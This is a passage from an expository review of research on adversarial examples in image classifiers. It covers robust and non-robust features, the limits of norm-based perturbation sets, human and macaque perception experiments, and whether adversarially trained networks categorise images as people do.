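If the limit of 0.2 applied to the data's own distance instead, the standard classifier would still score 97.9%. Ilyas and colleagues write that the standard classifier's vulnerability depends entirely on the true data distribution. That is right as long as the ℓ2 norm is fixed, but if the norm can vary and the data is fixed, the vulnerability depends entirely on the norm.

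The model also helps explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful to people. In the example, the standard classifier's score rises fastest in a direction 83° from the line joining the two class averages. With the blended covariance, the angle is 40°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this result.

Huang (2026) extends this idea in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* by defining robustness as a relation among the classification that must stay the same, the geometry of the data, the measure of a change's size and the mechanism that makes the change. The measure need not be a norm and can even be asymmetric, so that changing one picture into another counts as a larger change than changing it back.

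### Functions that agree on every picture

In comparing A and B, we assumed we already knew which functions count as features. The definition allows any function, which is why Nakkiran calls it vacuous. He does not prove that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data, but the proof is easy.

For any robust feature f, we can define a twin that equals f on every picture that can occur in the data and −f on everything else. The two functions have the same average, variance and correlation with the label, since these depend only on pictures that occur. If an attacker can always use an allowed change, such as adding a faint speckle, to turn a picture into one that never occurs, the twin equals −f on the changed picture. Since f on average still points towards the correct label after the worst allowed change, the twin then points towards the wrong label on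 average, at least as strongly.

Although nobody thinks that networks learn this twin, the argument shows that a feature's robustness depends on its values for altered pictures, and the data distribution does not determine those values. Even with the data and the norm fixed, one has to specify which functions count as features.

Restricting which functions count as features removes the problem. If the data vary in every direction, two linear features that agree on all the data must be the same feature, so no other linear feature matches A or B on all the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* instead counts only the values in a network's last layer before the output, which makes a feature "a property of a classifier". This definition is workable, but it requires choosing a network before listing a dataset's non-robust features.

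### Ensembles and containments

Useful, non-robust features can arise in different ways, even when they are linear. Goh looked for them in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the independent directions in which the pictures vary. Fine-grained patterns were less robust than coarse ones, but also less useful. No single direction was both very useful and very non-robust, so Goh combined directions to build features that were both.

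An *ensemble* is a sum of many fragile features, each almost useless on its own and given the sign that points towards the correct label. Average brightness in the earlier example with 10,000 grey pixels is an ensemble, because the pixels' independent variations largely cancel out in the sum. Goh thinks ensembles come closest to what Ilyas and colleagues mean by a non-robust feature.

A *containment* mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and is the "contaminated" feature described earlier. For example, let u be 1 for trucks and −1 for frogs, and let v be random noise, unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature u + 50v has a correlation of 0.89 with the label, all of it due to u. An attacker who can change u and v by 0.1 each can shift the feature by 5.1, of which 5 comes from v. That is easily enough to reverse the feature's sign, although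 the same attacker could not reverse the sign of u alone.

The formula for robustness cannot distinguish the two kinds, but the fixed-target experiment can. Goh found this surprising and called finding a definition that separates them an open problem. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that finding a more precise definition is important future work.

Whether something is an ensemble also depends on what counts as a single feature. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) points out that rotating the coordinates can spread one strong signal thinly over all of them, mixed with irrelevant variation. The same data can then look like a large collection of predictive but fragile features. With an ℓ2 limit, the rotation changes only the description of the data, not what an attacker can do to any given function.

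Usefulness can also be tested without correlation. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) considers a definition under which a feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its distribution nearly the same in both classes. Suppose a measurement is always 0 for cats, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability for dogs. Its average is 0 in both classes, so its correlation with the label is zero and it does not count as useful under the original definition. Under the alternative definition it is robust against small changes, because they cannot make the cat values look like the dog values.

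### Does a norm capture what people count as the same?

Researchers use norms because they need a way to approximate which changes preserve a picture's content. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an ImageNet example in which a nearly imperceptible change to a picture of a tennis ball has an ℓ2 size of 24.3. Another change, which removes the ball and leaves a strawberry, has a size of 23.2, so any ℓ2 limit that allows the first change also allows the second.

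In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested how often small changes to handwritten digits alter what people see. Their program took a digit and searched the training set for a digit of another class that resembled it after a slight rotation, shift or resizing. It then moved the first digit towards the second as far as the limit on the size of the change allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

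| Limit per pixel (max norm) | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another version of the attack kept the number of changed pixels low but could change each one by any amount. It succeeded on 55% of the digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

These changes expose a weakness in networks built to withstand attacks. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one such network would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits the program altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that a digit's correct label never changes within the limit.

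Tramèr and colleagues infer that datasets also contain *overly robust* features, which predict the label and withstand changes that alter what people see. They suggest that the number of bright pixels is one. It should be of very little use for telling whether a digit is an 8, but in the standard collection it predicts 8s fairly well and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel.

They also give an artificial example with two features. The first is a number equal to 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. The second is equal to 1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in general, but its sign nearly always matches the first's in the dataset because the dataset's makers removed unusual cases. An attacker who can change a number by at most 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. The defining feature is therefore non-robust under the formula and the accidental one is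 robust, which is the reverse of what the terms should mean.

The limits in the digit experiments are about ten times the 8/255 common for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. They cite no such case at 8/255 or below.

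A feature's worst-case correlation cannot rise when an attacker has more changes to choose from. Suppose that every change within a small norm limit leaves a picture's content alone. Then any feature that is non-robust within that limit is also non-robust under the full set of changes that people would accept, which may include rotations and different lighting. So the crudeness of norms doesn't cast doubt on non-robust features found with small enough limits, but it does cast doubt on features called robust, because an acceptable change outside the limit might reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues agree that norm-limited changes are a very small subset of those a network should withstand.

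### Can a better distance solve the problem?

One alternative to the norm is a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying every picture correctly. With an aligned distance, one example per class is enough to classify any new picture, because the nearest example always belongs to the same class. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 for two pictures with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

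So nobody can expect to find an aligned distance first and then use it to make classification easy. But robustness requires less than alignment. An aligned distance must place a poodle closer to every other dog than to any cat, while a perturbation set only has to contain changes to a particular picture of a poodle that leave it a picture of a poodle, and a cautious set can leave out doubtful cases.

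Other researchers train neural networks to measure similarity, such as DreamSim, which learns from people's judgements about which of two pictures is more like a third. *LipSim* (2023) altered pictures by amounts that were small in the ℓ2 norm and made DreamSim's choices differ from the human ones. A learned distance can therefore have the weakness it is meant to help measure. *LipSim* proposes a replacement with guaranteed robustness, but the guarantee only covers changes up to a certain size in the ℓ2 norm, so it still depends on a simple norm.

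### What people can tell apart

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, proposes starting from what people can tell apart instead of from a distance between inputs. Following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, he calls two inputs *indiscriminable* to a person at a given time if the person cannot then activate the knowledge that they are distinct. This depends on context, since two pictures that differ only in one corner are indiscriminable to a person until that person looks there. Kamberov calls two different inputs that a person cannot discriminate *Doppelgängers*, and he calls a classifier vulnerable if it gives such a pair different labels.

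Indiscriminability need not be *transitive*. A person may be unable to tell x from y or y from z, and still be able to tell x from z. According to Weber's law, a classic finding about perception, people notice a difference only if it exceeds a certain fraction of the stimulus. If the fraction for lifted weights were 10%, people could not tell 100 grams from 108 or 108 from 116, but they could tell 100 from 116, because the two 8-gram differences add up to a noticeable one.

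Suppose a program labels every weight from 100 to 200 grams as "light" or "heavy", and uses both labels. A chain of steps too small to notice connects any light weight to any heavy one. The label must change somewhere along the chain, and the two weights on either side of that step are Doppelgängers with different labels. No training method can prevent this. Kamberov calls a classification problem *well defined* only if the inputs fall into at least as many groups, with no such chain between them, as there are labels.

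Photographs probably don't meet this condition if every possible picture counts as an input, because one can blend a photograph of a cat into one of a dog in steps too small to see. But the argument only shows that some picture along the way is vulnerable, most likely an ambiguous blend. It doesn't explain why, for networks with standard training, a clear photograph of a cat is close to one that the network misclassifies.

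Non-transitivity by itself does not count against norms either. "Within ε of each other" is not transitive, since two steps of size ε can add up to 2ε. Under Weber's law, a distance even reproduces the judgements exactly, because two weights are indiscriminable if their logarithms differ by less than a fixed amount. As with measurement B, this depends on choosing the right scale. But no fixed scale can represent the dependence on context, because whether someone can tell the same two pictures apart may change with where they look.

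## Can people perceive what adversarial perturbations change?

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans. Buckner's definition of an adversarial attack requires that it change the answers of machines but not those of people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that such a definition would make it impossible to create adversarial examples for people. They prefer to test by experiment whether such examples can exist.

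People might respond to an altered picture in three ways:

- *Detection*: they can tell the altered picture from the original.
- *Bias*: the change shifts their choices towards the class the attacker wanted.
- *Categorisation*: they say that the picture shows that class.

People can notice a change to an image without seeing a different object in it. A scratch across a photograph of a cat is easy to detect, but it doesn't make the cat look like a dog. A faint change might also affect a close decision without making anyone call the cat a dog.

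### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on photographs from three pairs of classes (dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage). Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. At this speed people make some mistakes even on ordinary pictures, so small effects are easier to measure. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones, and the networks in the study had no such feedback.

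The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the eye's blurring. They limited the perturbations to 32/255 in the max norm, four times the 8/255 common in attacks on networks, and people could see them. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks not used in the attack.

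People made more mistakes with the real changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which republished the same data, puts the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

More mistakes could simply mean that the pictures were harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards "dog" or "cat" with a limit of 40/255, and made them choose between those two answers. Poor image quality would not favour either answer. People still chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, which is bias in the sense above. The effect was significant among fast answers but not among slow ones.

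With unlimited time, people still saw most of the altered pictures as their original class. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people without a time limit, and the participants misclassified 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may come from changes that cover important parts of a picture.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain may make people more robust when they can look for longer. They also suggest an alternative, that people may remain just as vulnerable with more time, but to different changes from those that fool networks without feedback. Only the first explanation implies that people are less sensitive than networks.

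### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a network has classified a picture. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In most of the experiments, participants learned that a machine had named the pictures and had to guess which name it gave.

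Many of the pictures were *fooling images*, patterns made from scratch that a network confidently labels as, say, a bagel. Others were digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with strange textures. So these experiments mostly did not test the small changes to a photograph that the definition of a non-robust feature concerns.

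Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure hides how often people agreed. When there are 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a participant with two matches counts as above chance. By the same method of counting, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

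| Task | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
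| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with strange textures | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The agreement is real but much weaker than it appears from the third column. In the two tasks with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures, including one that plainly looks like a chain-link fence.

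Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much people's agreement with the network depended on the choice of labels. They showed 200 people ten of the fooling images, each with the network's label and three wrong ones. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels matched something obvious in the picture, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one picture that the network classified as a volcano contains a bright orange curve. People could rule out most random labels, but they could not tell whether the curve belonged to a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The network had 1,000 labels to choose from and gave its answer over 99% confidence.

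The results also depended on the choice of images. Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images by following the gradients of two networks, and participants did no better than chance on any of them. They also selected images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Participants agreed with the networks on these when the wrong labels were random, but did slightly worse than chance when the labels were competitive. Agreement among many networks therefore does not guarantee that people will see the same thing in an image.

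#### Too faint to see, or visible but ignored?

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They argue that this inability may reveal little about how people recognise objects, because the change is too small for human eyes to detect and often too small for a screen to display. On this view, some perturbations mean nothing to people because human eyesight is limited.

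Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also misclassify objects after changes that people easily see but ignore, such as a new pose or different colours. A single method of making fooling images also produced some that people could interpret and some that they could not, with no sign that the uninterpretable ones depended on fainter details.

The two explanations can both be right about different attacks. If people can't see a non-robust feature, magnifying or sharpening the picture might let them use it. A clearer picture would not help people who see the feature but disregard it. For them, the feature is "incomprehensible" because of what they have learned to treat as relevant.

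### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether changes as small as those that fool networks also affect people. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes to pixel values were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself gave no reason to choose one over the other.

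In three experiments with about 390 people each, they compared different pairs:

1. One version changed to strengthen the networks' confidence in the correct class, and one changed to weaken it.
2. One version changed towards a new class, and one with the same change flipped from left to right.
3. Two versions changed towards two different new classes.

The third kind of pair is the most informative. Participants judged, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and in other trials they judged which looked more like the second class. Their choices depended on which class they were asked about, so they were not just picking the sharper or less damaged picture.

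The perturbations biased people's choices but rarely changed what they took a picture to show. On average, people picked the version that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two. When changes were limited to 2/255 in the third experiment, people picked that version 52% of the time, while a network not used in the attack did so 85.3% of the time. In a separate test, people made few errors when classifying single altered pictures, even at 16/255.

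These results contradict the strict claim that such perturbations mean nothing to people. They also show that the human eye can detect at least some of them, since a change that never reached the brain could not shift anyone's choice. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

It is less clear that these patterns are non-robust features. When people choose between two nearly identical versions of a picture, their choices can reveal a tiny shift in any feature, including a robust one that the attack is far too weak to reverse. In the earlier example of leakage, an attack could move a robust cat-or-dog feature by at most 0.1, so moving it up in one version and down in the other creates a difference of 0.2. Neither version of a dog would look like a cat, but a person might find one slightly more catlike.

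The attack method makes this more likely. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together and looked for changes that still worked after the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Such an attack favours features that many networks share, and there is evidence that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones.

In a further experiment with 396 people, participants preferred changes made with vision transformers to changes made with *convolutional* networks, the older design that includes ResNet-50. The transformers' changes contained more edges, and people had a weak tendency to choose the version with more edges in its perturbation. Edges outline shapes, so part of the bias may come from faint traces of ordinary visible features.

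### Changes that alter the category people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. They tested 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and the participant then chose one of nine kinds of animal.

The main limit on the size of a perturbation was 30 in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in one of these pictures, changes each number by about 20/255. Two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising objects.

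People's answers depended heavily on how the images were changed. When the researchers computed the changes for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand changes of up to 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When they aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, whereas guessing would give about 11%. Changes computed for a standard ResNet-50 had little effect on accuracy and did not move people towards the target. Blending in a random photograph of the target class within the same limit did not move them towards it either.

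The effect changed little as viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on a very brief glimpse, although even 800 milliseconds is short.

#### Were people mistaken?

A change of size 30 may alter what a picture shows. In the earlier tennis ball example, a change of 23.2 was enough to remove the ball and leave a strawberry. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, criticise other human studies because above a size of about 20 one can fool people simply by pasting in another object. They calculate that the limit Elsayed and colleagues used corresponds to a size of 48.7.

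The same criticism applies to the strongest effects that Gaziv and colleagues report. Some participants who answered "turtle" may have been right about the altered picture. People's tolerance of random noise does not rule this out, because random noise almost never looks like a turtle. But the effect began with smaller perturbations, and people chose the target more than 10% of the time once the limit on perturbation size reached about 9.

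#### Robust at one limit, non-robust at another

The perturbations that affected people most came from a network adversarially trained to rely on features that survive perturbations of size up to 3. When the limit is 30, an attacker can reverse many of those features, which can make them non-robust at that limit. Human vision seems to depend on such features too, though people needed perturbations about twice as large as the network did for the same disruption.

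This complicates the view that human limits define non-robustness. If people's answers change within a perturbation set, the set is too large for its purpose, and people may use some of the features that fail within it. The contrast between people and standard networks is clearer with smaller sets, where the networks rely heavily on patterns that barely influence what people report.

Adversarially trained networks are a useful guide to which changes affect people, but they do not necessarily classify pictures as people do in general. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found large disagreements between such networks and people in a study with 60 participants.

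### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

Behaviour alone does not show where in the visual system a perturbation loses its influence, so several groups have recorded from the *inferior temporal cortex* (IT) of macaque monkeys. IT is the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects, and Guo and colleagues compare it to the last layer of a network before the output.

They recorded from 21 sites in IT while a monkey looked at each picture for 100 milliseconds. An attack needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and attacked the network instead. They showed the monkey the altered pictures, used its responses to improve the network, and repeated this over six days.

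For each site they measured

sensitivity = E[ max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where r is the site's response, σ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary pictures, and δ is a change within the ℓ2 limit. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with the units of a network. At limits from 1 to 10, units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The true figure for the monkey may be higher still, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of its brain.

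A small change, of about 4, was enough on average to make a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred class as to those from its favourite. With a change of 10, the average response rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for favourite classes. Yet the altered pictures did not usually look like the favourite class.

Guo and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether people can detect such changes. Fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession, for 100 milliseconds each, and said whether the pictures were identical. When the only difference was a change of size 1 designed for the monkey's neurons, they were right 51% of the time (guessing gives 50%). They were right 97.4% of the time when the two photographs were different, so they were paying attention. The monkey's neurons responded measurably to changes of this size, but this compares human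 judgements with neurons from another species, and people might do better with more time.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, showed that such changes can be selective. They altered photographs to raise activity at chosen sites in three monkeys while disturbing the other sites as little as possible, usually working with about ten sites at a time. In one experiment, activity at three target sites rose by an average of 3.5, 3.8 and 5.4 standard deviations. A site's normal range, from lowest to highest, spans about 4 standard deviations.

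The changes looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, but they did not test this formally. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception. If so, people are protected from these changes because later processing makes little use of the signal that reaches IT, a late stage of the visual system. Guo and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. Their alternative is that primates' object recognition is less robust than people assume, which the results with 119 participants partly support.

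All of these changes came from adversarially trained networks, so they do not show that IT responds to the patterns standard networks use. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust version. The two predicted the neurons' responses to natural pictures almost equally well. But when the researchers used each network to design pictures that should raise a neuron's activity by set amounts, the results differed greatly, and the robust network's pictures controlled the neurons precisely. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince, Wang and colleagues that also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks. According to a talk on similar experiments, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), the robust network's pictures looked more like shapes and the other networks' more like textures.

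There is some evidence that the brain registers standard adversarial perturbations early in visual processing. Veerabadran and colleagues cite brain scans in which early visual cortex represented adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. They also cite a proposal that later processing filters out the adversarial signal, which would fit with how weakly standard attacks affect people's choices.

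## Do classifiers trained to be robust sort images as people do?

If non-robust features are the predictive patterns that human notions of similarity leave out, a network that stopped using them would rely only on patterns that people also use, and should sort images into much the same categories as people do. Adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features, so researchers can test this prediction on adversarially trained networks (*robust networks* for short).

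In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) expected robust networks to be closer to human vision, because they are trained to withstand perturbations that people are supposed to ignore. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) call the choice of perturbation set a *prior*, an assumption that researchers build into training about which features a network should learn.

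Tsipras and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with artificial data. One feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it almost perfectly. An attacker can shift every feature by a small amount. Standard training produces a linear classifier with over 99% accuracy on unaltered data and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the single strong feature, which gives it 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

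The strong feature survives because small changes cannot reverse its sign. Nothing in the mathematics requires it to be a feature that people use.

### Gradients and pictures that look meaningful

The early evidence came mostly from looking at pictures. The gradient of a network's loss has one number for each number in the input picture, so it can be displayed as an image showing which parts of the picture affect the loss most. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. They also attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger changes to the picture than those used in training. The attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original picture, while those on robust networks often produced pictures that looked like another class. They judged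 the results by eye and called their experiments "only exploratory".

Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated pictures and altered the first to bring the values it produced in a network's last layer before the output as close as possible to those produced by the second. Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of search to build their robustified pictures.

With a standard network, the altered picture tended to look like the first one, even though the network's internal values for it nearly matched those for the second. It came to look like the second picture when the network was robust, even for pictures from classes that the network had never seen in training. The robust network's values came close to those for the second picture only after changes much larger than those it had learned to withstand, so training against small changes also affected how it responded to much larger ones.

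Experiments with people later supported part of this. In one, Gaziv and colleagues found that altering images to fool robust networks also changed what people reported seeing, but altering them to fool standard networks did not.

Making a network more robust can also make its gradients less meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with the direction of change that would make a picture more probable as a natural image. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The paper argues that gradients look meaningful when a network is accurate and mainly ignores changes that lead away from natural images. A network that must withstand much larger changes may also have to ignore some that turn one natural image into another.

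### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

In vision science, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made each *model metamer* by adjusting a picture of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural picture at a chosen stage of a network. If the network ignores only differences that do not matter to people, people should recognise the same kind of object in both pictures.

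In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the pictures into 16 categories. People did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of standard networks, although the networks gave these pictures the same labels as the originals. They did no better on metamers from networks trained without labels.

Adversarial training made the metamers of every image network tested easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-stage metamers from robust networks less often than natural pictures.

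People's ability to recognise a network's metamers depended less on how robust the network was than on whether it had been adversarially trained. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. The researchers concluded that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself is not the cause.

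When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either, so much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network. Adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities, which would make the network's metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Ordinary pictures are a poor test of whether a network has human-like categories, because any accurate network will give mostly the same answers as people. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the picture. Owners often photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could be very accurate and still have little in common with human vision.

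One proposal is to test networks on *controversial stimuli*, pictures made so that two networks confidently disagree about them. If one network labels a picture "3" and the other labels it "7", a person can agree with at most one of them. People judge the finished picture, so this method doesn't need to assume, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, that a small change leaves the correct label the same.

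According to a later summary by Reznik and colleagues, Golan and colleagues found that when a robust network and a standard one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in the image. This shows that the networks differ from human vision, but it tests their categories less directly, because classifiers learn to distinguish objects from one another, not from meaningless patterns.

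#### The 2026 experiment

In a test with pictures that contained object-like forms, Reznik and colleagues used four robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four were trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 in the max norm.

To make a picture, the researchers chose two of the networks and gave each a different target class, A for one and B for the other. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

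−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that one network assigns to A, and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the other assigns to B. The sum is close to zero only if both networks are almost certain of their different answers.

The researchers used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, and searched over 130 numbers that control its output rather than adjusting pixels directly. Two of these numbers set the mix of the two target classes. The evolutionary search tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones.

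The eight classes included lions, golden retrievers, race cars and container ships. For each combination of the 6 pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, the researchers ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement. This gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

Sixty people then took part online. Each saw 168 of the pictures, with no time limit, and chose between the two target classes. They also said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture.

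The table shows how often the networks' answers matched individual participants' choices. The last column shows how well the majority choice of the other nine participants predicted the same choices.

| Test | Networks | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks, pictures made to target them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Same pictures, participant certain | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| 17 further robust networks, all pictures | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

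None of the four targeted networks did significantly better than guessing, even on the pictures on which all ten participants agreed, so ambiguous pictures do not explain the result. On a score from −1 to 1 that took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks corresponded weakly with people (0.10 for ResNet-101 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L), and the two transformers showed no statistically significant correspondence.

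#### What the selection of pictures limits

The pictures had to be hard, because pictures on which all the networks agree don't help identify which network is most like people. But choosing hard pictures affects how to interpret the figures near 50%.

The pictures were chosen because the two networks disagreed about them, and participants could choose only between the networks' answers, so every choice matched exactly one network. The pair's average agreement with participants is therefore 50%, even if both networks match people on nearly every ordinary picture.

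A single network could have scored much higher, though. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the four networks, with a realistic amount of variation, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures targeting it. So the experiment is good evidence that none of the four categorises images as people do, and that none is clearly closer to people than the others. It does not show that robust networks agree with people only half the time in general.

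Results for networks that a picture did not target give a better measure of the gap, because the design does not force them towards 50%. The original four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other networks. The 17 further networks, which played no part in making or choosing the pictures, averaged 67.3%. The fairest comparison for that average is the 81.3% rate at which one participant agreed with another, so the networks differed from people more than people differed from each other.

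Even this gap of 14 percentage points may be larger than it would be for typical pictures. The researchers chose pictures on which robust networks disagree, and the 17 further networks were trained on the same photographs to withstand the same kind of change. The experiment also covered only eight classes, and it included no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training narrowed the gap.

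The comparison of 17 networks provides some evidence about whether further gains in robustness would increase agreement with people. The networks' accuracy under attack ranged from 42% to 64%, but the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often. A sample this small could have missed a modest relationship, but the metamer study found much the same in a larger group.

### Comparisons with the brain

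A network could give the same answers as people for different reasons, or different answers because of a small difference late in processing. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, therefore compared internal activity. They used recordings made while two macaques looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. The recordings covered 100 neurons in each monkey, from IT and from V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway.

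For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the direction in the monkey's neural activity that best separated the two. A picture's position along this direction is its *decision variable*, which indicates how clearly the activity identifies it as a car or a plane. They calculated the same quantity from each network's last layer before the output. Within each class, they then correlated the monkey's decision variables with the network's to measure whether the same pictures were clear or borderline cases for both, and corrected the correlation for measurement noise.

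| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks and one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks of different designs much more similar to each other, but no more similar to the monkeys. If robust networks resemble each other because they all stopped using the same fragile patterns, the patterns they still use are not the ones monkeys rely on.

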